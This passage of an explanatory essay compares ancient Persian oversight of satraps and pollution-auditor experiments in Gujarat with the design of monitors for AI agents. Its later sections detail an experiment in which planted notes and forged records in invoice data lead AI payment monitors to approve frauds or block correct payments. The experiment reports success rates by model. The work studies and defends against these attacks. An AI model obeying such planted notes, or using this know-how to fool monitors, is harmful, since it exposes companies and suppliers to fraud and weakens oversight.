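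In the spring of 401 BCE Cyrus gathered his forces, including about 8,000 Greeks, at Sardis and announced that he would drive out the Pisidians. Tissaphernes judged the army too large for that purpose and rode with about 500 horsemen to warn the king. This time Artaxerxes began to prepare. By Rop's account, Cyrus took 185 days to reach Cunaxa in Babylonia, which gave the king time to assemble an army at least as large as Cyrus's. Cyrus died in the battle there.

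### How much the king knew

The historian Pierre Briant doubted that Artaxerxes could have missed all this, and wrote of the king's "strange blindness". Briant proposed that the war began soon after Cyrus returned to Sardis in late 404 or early 403 BCE, and that the king ordered local officials to fight Cyrus.

Briant relied partly on a story in Diodorus, a Greek historian of the first century BCE, who took it from the earlier writer Ephorus. In this version the Athenian exile Alcibiades learns of Cyrus's plans and asks Pharnabazus for permission to travel to the king. Pharnabazus refuses and sends his own men with the news. When Alcibiades sets out anyway, Pharnabazus has him killed so that nobody else can take the credit.

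Rop finds the story incoherent. Pharnabazus could have escorted Alcibiades to court as a witness and taken the credit. Couriers sent at once would have arrived long before a foreigner without permission to use the royal roads. Most other ancient writers say Pharnabazus killed Alcibiades to please the Spartans. Rop suspects the story grew out of Pharnabazus's efforts to clear himself after the revolt, since he had probably supplied Cyrus with cavalry and had let Clearchus march through his province.

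Głogowski (2020), in *Cyrus the Younger and his Persians*, defends Briant. He considers it unproven that Pharnabazus needed an excuse, and notes that Diodorus, who could read the earlier histories in full, later accepts that the warning took place. Głogowski's stronger argument rests on Cyrus's words at a trial during the march, as Xenophon reports them. Cyrus says that Orontas fought him from the citadel "at the bidding, as he himself said, of my brother". Rop takes the Greek word translated as "bidding" to mean that the king had appointed Orontas to the post, but Głogowski and several English translators take it to mean that the king had ordered him to make war.

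Głogowski's reading of what Cyrus meant is more natural, but Cyrus's sentence is weak evidence that Artaxerxes gave the order. Cyrus was prosecuting Orontas and repeating what he said Orontas had told him. Clearchus, who was in the tent, then described the trial to the other Greeks. Rop can also point out that Cyrus pardoned Orontas twice and was later ready to give him a thousand horsemen, which would be strange if Orontas had fought two serious wars against him.

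| Question | Xenophon | Rop | Głogowski, following Briant |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did open conflict with the king begin? | 401 BCE | 401 BCE, when Cyrus burned a governor's palace in Syria | Soon after Cyrus returned to Sardis |
| What did the king think before 401? | The soldiers were for a war with Tissaphernes | Cyrus was ambitious but not much of a threat | Cyrus was already an enemy |
| Why did Cyrus keep sending tribute? | It helped to keep the king content | He was still acting as a loyal satrap | It persuaded his own Persian followers that he still recognised the king |

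All three accounts allow that Artaxerxes failed to foresee a march on Babylonia. They differ on whether he misjudged Cyrus's loyalty or only how far Cyrus would go. If Głogowski is right, the king knew enough to act against his brother in 403 but lacked the means, since he was also preparing to reconquer Egypt.

### Why warnings failed

Some reports never reached the king. Orontas, for example, tried to change sides during the march. He offered Cyrus toward off the royal cavalry, who were burning fodder ahead of the army, by taking a thousand horsemen to destroy them before they could report to the king. He then wrote to Artaxerxes, promising to bring the horsemen over to the king's side, but the man he trusted with the letter gave it to Cyrus. After his trial, guards led Orontas into a tent, and nobody saw him again.

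Artaxerxes was not expecting this letter, so he could learn nothing from its absence. Darius was better placed when Oroetes killed his messenger, because he expected the man to return. Regular reports give a principal the same advantage. If an agent blocks one, the principal can notice that it is missing.

Cyrus may have executed a royal secretary as well. At Dana, in Cappadocia, he put to death a Persian named Megaphernes for plotting against him. Xenophon gives Megaphernes a rare title that scholars have variously translated as dyer of purple, standard-bearer, musician or scribe. Głogowski prefers "scribe" and suspects that such a man might also have discreetly kept watch for the king. That would make Megaphernes the best candidate for a secretary who opposed a rebel, but Xenophon does not say what Megaphernes was planning or whether he had written to anyone.

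Other reports arrived but carried little weight because they came from a rival, Tissaphernes. He had lost rank when Cyrus took command in 407 BCE and stood to gain from Cyrus's fall, and he won promotion after Cunaxa. A rival has no wish to hide a satrap's faults, but he may invent them, as a rewarded informant may.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a king might reasonably discount such a man. Suppose that one satrap in twenty is plotting, and that a rival reports every real plot but also accuses half of the innocent satraps. His accusation raises the chance of a plot from 5% to only about 10%. If a disinterested official also reports every real plot but accuses only one innocent satrap in twenty, his accusation raises the chance to about 51%. Consulting a second rival may not help much. Cyrus's appointment had demoted both Tissaphernes and Pharnabazus, so they had the same reason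 to accuse him.

Tissaphernes's report in 401 was better than his first accusation because other people could check it. Anyone near the route could see the size of the army and the direction it was taking. Rop argues that Artaxerxes still did not rely on Tissaphernes's word alone. The king levied some troops, had a defensive trench dug near Babylon and ordered officials to watch Cyrus's progress, but put off declaring Cyrus a rebel while there was any chance that he really was marching against the Pisidians. These precautions would have wasted little if Tissaphernes had been lying again. Rop names the general Abrocomas as one of the observers, but he may have been too far away to observe anything. Głogowski places him in southern Phoenicia, preparing to invade Egypt, and he reached Cunaxa five days after the battle.

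On Xenophon's account, the tribute misled Artaxerxes in a different way, because he took it as a sign of loyalty. Rop finds this understandable, since the king may have been receiving payments for Ionia from both satraps. But a satrap who is not yet ready to rebel also has good reason to pay on time. The tribute showed that Cyrus could raise money from his cities, which he needed to do for a revolt as much as for loyal service.

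The king would have learned more from Cyrus's spending. The gold for Clearchus and the pay for Aristippus's 4,000 men went to places where a satrap of Lydia had no obvious reason to send money. A treasurer who reported these payments to the king could have exposed the plan without knowing Cyrus's intentions. No surviving account mentions such a report.

### The revolts of the 360s and the limits of the evidence

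Several satraps in western Anatolia defied Artaxerxes again in the 360s BCE. Datames, one of his best commanders, learned that jealous courtiers were speaking against him and rebelled before the king could recall him. Autophradates, the satrap of Lydia, led royal armies against the rebels and then joined them for a time. Rivalry between neighbours could drive a useful man into revolt, and it did not stop neighbours from cooperating against the king. It also helped the king when the rebel Orontes arrested his fellow leaders and handed them over. Briant stresses that revolts in this period are hard to distinguish from feuds between satraps, which suggests that the king may have had the same difficulty.

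The stories of Oroetes and Cyrus make it plausible that a king could turn a governor's guards against him, and that a governor could deceive a king who had other officials nearby, but they don't show how often either happened. Greek writers recorded dramatic revolts but could not record a satrap who thought about rebelling and decided against it because of the garrison above his city. Rop observes that no satrap except Cyrus seriously threatened to overthrow an Achaemenid king. Fear of the king's officials may explain this, but so may the wealth that satraps enjoyed while they stayed loyal.

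## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the monitor

The Persian king appointed his garrison commanders but left the satraps to feed them, and historians cannot compare that arrangement with another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that made such a comparison for factories and their pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors, while others had to accept an auditor they neither chose nor paid.

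### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to have a private audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sends the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Here the regulator is the principal, the auditor is the monitor, and the factory is the agent.

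The court that created the system foresaw some of the dangers. Audit firms could not inspect the same factory more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But the factory still chose and paid its auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped firms get work.

Many auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken, because their fees were too low to cover a proper audit. Auditing a textile plant properly, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees in travel, sampling and laboratory tests. Factories in the ordinary system paid 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners then sued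 to abolish the audits, partly because the regulator did not act on them, but they lost.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
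- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges held certificates for a different class of factory, so they could not hope to win business from the ones they rechecked.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

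Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories in the ordinary system. Auditors had reported 7% of factories in that system as over the legal limit for suspended particles (soot and dust), but the rechecks found 59% over it. The auditors also placed 73% of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. A figure in this range satisfied the law and was less likely to attract attention than an implausibly low one.

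Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced such false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Under the reform, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the reformed rules. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from better auditors joining the reformed system.

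The reform also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The exact size is uncertain because a few factories in the ordinary group had extremely high readings, and capping these lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues consider the readings genuine because those factories had a history of violations.

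The share of readings within the limit hardly changed because the regulator rarely acted on small violations. When a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

Honest auditors also could not help with the roughly three in ten factories in each group that filed no report in a given year. In the ordinary group, these seem to have included some especially dirty factories. The regulator could at least see which reports were missing, and the law allowed it to close a factory that failed to file.

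### Which change mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have taken more factories than the two cities had. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor whose work was never rechecked could pocket the higher fee or hand part of it back to the factory. Even with rechecks, an auditor who hoped to be rehired would gain from leniency if auditors were not assigned at random.

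Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. It did not jump in the ordinary group. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more candid, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction, and something else may have changed at the same time.

A later reform in Italy changed who chose the auditor, on a much larger scale. Mayors had appointed the professionals who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, 57% were serving again after a first term and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards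 each figure was about 1% or less.

Towns with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their budget surplus by 8%. They raised the money by collecting over 20% more property tax, apparently from owners whose tax evasion mayors had tolerated, and did not cut spending. The effect was larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second, which suggests that the prospect of reappointment had been one reason for leniency. However, the law also brought in thousands of new auditors, who accounted for most of the improvement in small towns.

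The evidence from company audits in South Korea is mixed. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found no improvement in several indirect measures of audit quality, including hours worked and the frequency of critical opinions, when the regulator chose a company's auditor. In 2019 Korea introduced a general rule under which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator then chooses for three. Kim and Kim associate the rule with better financial reporting. A Korean-language study, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구* (2025), found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator chose the auditor, but rose where the previous auditor had served the company for six years or more.

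The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that one sign of manipulated profits had already disappeared in the year before the regulator's auditors arrived. Korean companies conclude that replacing the auditor is enough to bring the improvements and that the regulator need not choose the new one. An outgoing auditor who expects a stranger to read the files does have reason to tidy them, just as an auditor in Gujarat had reason to take a careful reading if a college might repeat it. But if the company picked the successor, it could pick a lenient one, and the outgoing auditor would have less to fear.

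The results in Gujarat and Korea may differ partly because an outsider can verify a pollution reading more easily than a company audit. A technician can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number, whereas the quality of a company audit depends on many judgements that are expensive to repeat. The Korean regulator also selected certain companies, so Bae and colleagues did not have random assignment.

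The experiment convinced Gujarat's regulator, which issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. Italy partly reversed its reform in 2019, when the larger towns won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

### The price of silence

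The economist Jean Tirole developed the standard theory of monitors who make deals with the people they watch. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, revised and published in 1986) is about a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, an engineer inspects a sample, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the engineer and the worker cannot make private deals, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, because he gains nothing by lying. The owner can then base the worker's pay on the engineer's count. But this gives the worker a reason to bribe the engineer to undercount, and if they can do so secretly, both gain at the owner's expense. The bribe can be money or any other favour that the owner cannot see. A long relationship makes it easier for them to trust each other to keep the bargain, and Tirole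 suggests that this is why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post.

In the 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it, and the principal can keep him honest by outbidding the agent. Suppose that hiding a fault is worth 100 to a factory. It will pay up to 100 for the auditor's silence, but secret payments are inefficient. A middleman may take a cut, or the auditor may receive a favour that is worth less to him than it costs the factory. If 40% of any bribe disappears in this way, at most 60 reaches the auditor, so he does better to report the fault as long as the principal pays him more than 60 for doing so. With S for the value of silence and λ for the share of the bribe that disappears:

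reward for reporting > (1 − λ) × S

Heavier fines increase the reward a principal must pay for honesty. If the fine doubles and silence is worth 200, the reward must exceed 120. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) show in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that, for this reason, a principal should not aim for maximum deterrence, even when the law does not limit punishment.

Making bribes harder to pay lowers the reward needed to get an auditor to report a fault. Random assignment should do this, because the factory and the auditor do not know each other and may never meet again. Rechecks also help, because they make silence worth less to the factory and riskier for the auditor. Suppose an independent technician repeats 20% of the auditor's readings and always finds a hidden fault. Silence is then worth only 80 to the factory, of which 48 can reach the auditor. If an auditor caught hiding a fault loses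 150 in future fees, his expected loss is 30, so a reward of just over 18 is enough to make reporting the fault more profitable than taking the bribe.

| Situation | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|
| Silence is worth 100 and 40% of a bribe disappears | 60 |
| The same, but a heavier fine makes silence worth 200 | 120 |
| Silence is worth 100 and 70% of a bribe disappears | 30 |
| Silence is worth 100, 40% of a bribe disappears, 20% of readings are rechecked and a caught auditor loses 150 | 18 |

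The last row also shows why a well-paid auditor may need no separate reward. If he had 240 in future fees to lose, his expected loss would be 48, equal to the largest bribe he could receive.

### Second auditors and false accusations

The colleges in Gujarat did roughly the job of the external auditor in Kofman and Lawarree's model. The model has an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude, and an external one, who costs money but never colludes. A principal who can afford only a few external audits can use them to check the internal auditor's work, as in the 20% rechecks above.

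Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor is honest. In practice he needs protection too, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the reform in Gujarat might have worked less well over a longer period if the colleges had begun colluding with the auditors. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that if a principal cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits, an auditor who is easy to compromise can be useless even when the penalties for fraud are severe.

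Rewards are also wasteful when most auditors are honest. A later paper, *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), considers a principal who does not know which auditors take bribes and so must reward them all. Suppose ten auditors each find a fault and only one would hide it for money. Paying each just over 60 costs more than 600 and produces one extra report. Unless that report is worth more than 600, the principal does better to tolerate some bribery.

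A greater danger is that the reward will encourage auditors to invent faults, as the Persian king's presents to informants may have done. An auditor who can fabricate evidence might collect 60 for accusing an honest factory, or demand money from the factory not to. The bonus in Gujarat reduced this danger because it paid auditors for matching the rechecks, so they gained nothing by exaggerating.

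A principal who pays for accusations can verify each one before paying. This is usually practical because accusations are rarer than clean reports. If 50 of 1,000 actions are faulty and the auditor reports them all, checking every accusation and a random fifth of the other 950 actions takes 240 checks. Checking only the accusations would take 50, but would never reveal a fault the auditor had agreed to hide.

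### Choosing and paying the monitors of AI agents

Money may not motivate an AI monitor, but it does motivate the people and companies that select, configure and sell one.

A vendor might sell a company both a purchasing agent and the program that monitors the agent's purchases. Every fault the monitor reports makes the agent look worse and may lead the company not to renew. No bribe has to change hands, so no value is lost in transferring one. In the worked example, λ falls to zero and the reward for reporting a fault has to exceed the full 100. Even an honest vendor will gradually make its monitor more lenient if it keeps adjusting it in response to complaints, because customers complain more often about false alarms than about missed faults, which they don't notice.

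The vendor's monitor may still be worth having, because the vendor knows better than anyone how its agent tends to fail. Vannutelli found a similar tension in Italy, where the reform did the most good in towns whose auditors had been at greatest risk of capture, but also did more good when the new auditor had more expertise. A buyer could use the vendor's monitor for every purchase and pay another company to recheck a random sample of the purchases the monitor approved. Payments are fairly easy to recheck against bank records and invoices, but work such as software design is harder because two competent reviewers may disagree.

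Auditors of AI developers face much the same conflict as those in Gujarat, because the developer usually selects them and often pays them, while customers and governments rely on their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes rules for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Payment should not depend on the result, lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and people should wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. In early 2026, most contracts were confidential and negotiated case by case, and some auditors' names were not public.

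Under these rules, auditors would still be hoping for the next contract, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They discuss having insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy pay instead, but recommend none because there is too little evidence. They want research on the alternatives and progress towards adopting one by the end of 2026. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, this is true only if their policies cover the damage, and governments had not yet settled whether insurers could exclude AI risks. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would benefit from greater demand for audits, although this does not make their concerns about payment less plausible.

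Changing who pays the auditor would not solve the problem of access. An auditor needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models and internal records, and a developer that dislikes a report can be less helpful next time. Such help is the kind of favour Tirole had in mind when he wrote that hidden payments need not be money. Even if a levy paid every auditor equally, developers could still reward auditors with access unless the law or a standard contract guaranteed it. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators.

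Random assignment would be hard to copy for AI because there are so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to take similar measurements. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most capable models, and many specialise in one subject, such as biological weapons or deception. There are also few developers to audit. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is considered a threat to the auditor's independence. To stay within the 10% limit, an auditor that earned equal fees from every client would need at least ten clients, and the market may not have that many.

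Companies that use AI agents can more easily copy the experiment internally. Suppose a product team's bonus depends on how many purchases its agent completes, and the team also chooses the agent's monitor. The team could test five monitors on last month's purchases and keep the one that flagged the fewest. A factory in Gujarat had to find a lenient auditor by reputation, but the team could find a lenient monitor in an afternoon and describe the choice as reducing false alarms.

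To prevent this, the finance department could choose the monitor, pay for it from a central budget and decide when it may block a purchase. Someone outside the product team would recheck every objection and a random sample of approvals. The staff responsible for the monitor would earn bonuses when its results matched the rechecks. Paying them for each blocked purchase would reward false alarms, and paying them for completed purchases would give them the product team's incentives.

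## Payment approval: monitors that check different records

A finance department that chooses its own monitors still has to decide which records each will read. Accountants faced this question long before AI, because a clerk who can order goods, confirm their arrival and pay for them can also pay for goods that never existed.

### How accountants divide a payment

The usual safeguard in payment approval is segregation of duties, meaning no one person controls every step of a transaction. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rules for federal agencies, distinguishes four jobs: authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the goods or money.

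Dividing the work also means that different people write the records. In a three-way match, the accounts department compares the purchase order, the goods receipt and the supplier's invoice before it pays. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires this for all goods that pass through the receiving department, and the person who will use the goods signs the receipt. If a company orders 40 chairs at $100 each, the warehouse signs for 40, and the supplier bills for 50, the accounts clerk will notice the extra $1,000 without knowing anything about chairs. A wholly invented invoice also fails because no order or receipt matches it.

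The invoice is the weakest of the three records as evidence because the supplier who wants the money writes it. In *Title 7* (1995), a reply to congressional staff, GAO accepts that an agency may pay without an invoice if the agency matches the goods received to the order and guards against early and duplicate payments.

The US Defense Department normally requires all three documents. Its *Commercial Payment Vouchers and Supporting Documentation* (2024) also bars the office that prepares a payment from changing the contract, so the office cannot remove a mismatch that way. The officers who certify payments are personally liable for improper ones, which gives them a reason to look for faults.

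GAO warns that segregation of duties cannot rule out collusion. The three-way match also has a gap, because it compares items, quantities and prices but not the bank account to be paid. If a criminal copies a genuine invoice and changes only the account, the invoice will still match the order and the receipt. To catch this, the accounts department has to compare the account with its own file of vendor details and confirm any change to that file independently.

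### Three readers of one invoice

Suppose three AI models now do the clerk's job, and all three check a proposed payment against the same forged invoice e-mail, which gives the criminal's account number. Each model finds that the account numbers match and approves the payment. However capable the models are, they amount to one checker, and the correlation in the joint-miss formula is close to 1.

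Three cheaper models would do better if one read the invoice, another read the company's vendor record and another read the supplier's own web portal. The forged e-mail would then deceive only the model that read it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses this comparison to introduce an experiment with payment monitors. Accountants have long relied on the principle of checking different records, but Zanolini found that designers of AI monitors rarely do. In most of the designs he reviewed, every monitor sees everything the agent did, and the designer averages the monitors' scores or counts their votes.

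### The experiment

In Zanolini's test, an agent proposes a payment, specifying the recipient, account, amount, currency and reference, and attaches a written justification. The user's request names the vendor but not the account or the amount. A monitor has to look these up in the invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record or the supplier's portal. Each record contains all the facts the monitor needs.

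Zanolini used four small open-weight models, which anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral AI's Ministral 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. He made twelve monitors by setting up each model three times, once for each record. Every monitor also saw the request, the proposed payment and the justification. A program called the gateway released the money only when the required monitors had approved.

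Some payments were frauds that an attacker wanted approved, and others were correct payments that the attacker wanted blocked. The attacker could forge a record to give false facts to the monitors that read it, or plant a note to persuade monitors to reach a particular verdict. A note in the justification reached all twelve monitors, but a note in one record reached only the monitors that read that record.

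Zanolini ran a pilot with 2,200 test cases and then a confirmation with 6,560 new ones. He pre-registered both, fixing his hypotheses and pass marks before he queried any model. The pilot failed its main test. Zanolini had used a theory from distributed computing, the study of how networked computers can agree when some of them fail. He had made a single list of the groups of monitors that failed together. Two of these groups together included all twelve monitors, and under the theory, no approval rule can be dependable when that happens.

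He saw that both groups had blocked correct payments and neither had approved a fraud, so he made separate lists for the two kinds of mistake. Because he had this idea after seeing the data, he ran the confirmation to test it on new payments and new notes.

### Approving a fraud and blocking a correct payment

In the confirmation, wrong approvals were confined to monitors that read the same record in 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases. This is partly by design, since a forged invoice cannot deceive a monitor that never reads it. The results for the justification are more informative because all the monitors read it. A persuasive note there could have led readers of all three records to approve a fraud, but in the pilot such notes produced only one wrong approval in 4,320 verdicts. Zanolini used a stronger attacker in the confirmation, and its best notes won approval for only 8.3% of the frauds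 it practised on.

Blocking a correct payment was much easier. Zanolini tested 38 notes, each placed in the justification and aimed at one or two of the model families. All 38 made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen had the same effect on Qwen, nine on Llama and none on Gemma. These false alarms came from monitors of all three records.

The asymmetry probably exists because a monitor can check a claim that a payment is correct. To approve a fraud, it has to accept an account number that differs from the one in its record, and a note can't remove that difference. But a doubt is enough for it to block a payment, and an invoice contains little that would settle a doubt about the vendor's honesty.

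The asymmetry also depends on the instructions that Zanolini gave the monitors. Under an early version, Llama approved six of 20 undisguised frauds when it read the vendor record, while reporting that the amounts matched. Before testing any attacks, Zanolini told the monitors to compare each payment field by field, and none then approved any of the 20 frauds. He acknowledges this change probably helped produce the clean result. With looser instructions, notes in the justification might well have led monitors reading different records to approve the same fraud.

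A company can release a wrongly blocked payment later, but it may never recover a fraudulent one. Even so, someone who can block payments at will can harm a supplier, or send the staff so many disputed payments that they loosen the rule. A company therefore cannot solve the problem by choosing monitors that refuse whenever they are unsure. Ministral, which followed every blocking note, was also the model least likely to approve a fraud because of a note. When a note in one record stated that the vendor's account had changed, Llama and Qwen approved nearly half of the frauds and Gemma a third, but Ministral only 1%.

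### The agent's own justification

Zanolini had separated the monitors' evidence by giving each one a single record. But every monitor also read the justification written by the agent, so their evidence was no longer fully separate. It was as if the treasurer and the garrison commander kept separate books but both read the same letter from the satrap before forming their opinions.

Zanolini measured the effect by repeating 1,480 cases with the justification hidden. No attack then misled any monitor in as many as half of its cases. The most effective note led one model family to block 6.7% of correct payments, compared with 5% without an attack. Zanolini treats this as a check on how the notes reached the monitors. Hiding the justification removed the notes but did not make the models harder to mislead, and a note inside a record would still reach the monitors that read it.

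In this experiment the monitors lost nothing useful, because the records contained every fact they needed. An actual company may want to know why the agent is paying only part of a bill. It could show the explanation only to the employee who reviews refused payments. Or it could have the agent replace the explanation with an order number that a monitor can look up.

### Counting records instead of votes

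Four of the twelve monitors read each record. If someone forges the invoice, its four readers approve the fraudulent payment, so a safe vote must require at least five approvals. But if a planted note persuades eight monitors to block a correct payment, only four approve and the payment fails. The gateway receives four approvals in both cases, so no simple approval threshold can distinguish them.

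The records that the approvers read can be used to distinguish the fraud from a correct payment under a blocking attack. In the fraud, all four approvers have read the same record, the invoice. In the pilot, the monitors that still approved a correct payment after a blocking attack had always read at least two different records between them. Zanolini's rule therefore ignores the number of votes and releases a payment when its approvers have together read at least two different records.

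He compared this rule with several kinds of vote on attacks that he had not used to tune any of them. The weighted vote in the table gives more weight to monitors that were more accurate during tuning.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any five of twelve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
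| Majority (seven of twelve) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All twelve | 0% | 99.3% |

These percentages allow a fair comparison between the rules, but they are not a forecast for an ordinary day, because attackers interfered with most of the payments in the test. Zanolini had decided in advance that a difference of five percentage points would matter in practice, and he found 6.5, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 9.8. When he tuned the rules without the notes aimed at one model family and then tested them on those notes, the differences shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, and three of the four were below five. Counting records therefore seems to help against unfamiliar attacks too, though by less.

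The two-record rule approved 0.1% of frauds because, when one record was forged, a monitor reading another occasionally made a stray mistake. Zanolini also tried a stricter version, which required at least two approvals to remain after excluding those based on any one record. This eliminated these mistaken approvals but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### Which approvals suffice

Suppose a company owes a printer $4,800 and has three monitors. An AI model reads the invoice e-mail. Two rule engines, fixed programs that compare fields such as account numbers and amounts, check the vendor record and the portal. They do not interpret text, so a planted note has no effect on them.

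| Situation | Model (invoice) | Engine (vendor record) | Engine (portal) | Two-record rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment, no attack | Approves | Approves | Approves | Pays |
| Correct payment, planted note | Blocks | Approves | Approves | Pays |
| Correct payment, forged vendor record | Approves | Blocks | Approves | Pays |
| Fraud, forged invoice | Approves | Blocks | Blocks | Refuses |
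| Fraud, forged invoice and portal | Approves | Blocks | Approves | Pays the criminal |

Releasing the money requires at least two of these three approvals. If the company added two more models to read the invoice, their approvals and the original model's would still count as one, because all three models read the same record, and the money would not be released. As the last row shows, an attacker who can forge two of the records can defeat the rule.

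Suppose another AI model replaces the engine on the portal. A note planted in the justification may cause both models to block a correct payment, leaving only the engine on the vendor record to approve it. If the vendor record is forged, that engine approves a fraudulent payment and both models block it. The gateway receives the same verdicts in both cases, so no rule can get both right. If it pays on the engine's approval alone, the forgery succeeds, but if it refuses, anyone who can plant a note can stop a correct payment.

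The twelve language-model monitors had this weakness. They would pass Zanolini's pre-registered worst-case test only if no blocking attack left all the remaining approvers reading the same record, and they failed because of a single note. That note, aimed at Gemma alone, made ten of the monitors reject at least half of the correct payments. The other two, Qwen and Gemma, were both reading the invoice. Zanolini had prepared six other notes specifically to cause this failure, but none of them did. He reported the worst-case result as negative, as he had promised in advance.

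The failure did less practical damage than it might have. Seven of the ten monitors rejected only 50% to 65% of the correct payments, so a monitor reading a second record often still approved the payment. Zanolini also let a simulated attacker choose the most damaging of 84 kinds of attack against each rule. The attacker blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-record rule, 60% under the weighted vote and all of them under a majority vote. However, a more persuasive note could do more damage, and the test was meant to rule that out.

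Adding a rule engine that checks the vendor record fixed the weakness for all the attacks Zanolini measured. Under the note that had caused the failure, the engine and the two invoice readers still approved, so the payment had approval from two records. In this thirteen-monitor version, which Zanolini had pre-registered as a secondary test, the two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. The engine makes little difference as one vote among thirteen, but under the two-record rule its approval counts for an entire record.

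A more powerful attacker could both persuade every AI model and forge the vendor record. The engine and the models would then all object to a correct payment. To withstand an attacker who can persuade all the models and forge b records, a company needs 2b + 1 rule engines, each checking a separate record, and must require approval from b + 1 of them. If the attacker can forge one record, the company needs three engines, so that the two that aren't misled can still approve the payment.

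Three rule engines would need no AI models beside them, as Zanolini concedes for his payment task. The case for models is that much of the evidence is not in a form an engine can compare. Finding the amount in an e-mail takes some reading, and comparing fields cannot establish whether a contract clause is acceptable. People could make these judgements, but they are too slow to check every action. Zanolini therefore recommends combining models with at least one rule engine and sending refused payments to a person. That person should not treat a refusal as proof of fraud, since one planted note can produce ten objections to a correct payment.

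### Larger models

Zanolini later gave 340 of the pilot's cases to larger models. He did not pre-register these runs, and he reused the attacks he had prepared for the small models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon approved a fraud only when they read a forged record. The only effect of the planted notes was that one made Argon block a correct payment.

DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved more like the small models, although it is far larger. Notes in the justification made it reject 45% of correct payments. When its record contained a note about a change of account, it approved 22 of 52 frauds. A company therefore cannot tell from a model's size whether planted notes will influence the model.

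Zanolini also tested notes tailored to Opus. In one run, the notes misled Opus in none of 640 verdicts. In another, Opus approved no fraudulent payments but blocked 11 of 320 correct ones. The search for these notes cost about $76, and a criminal seeking a large payment could spend far more.

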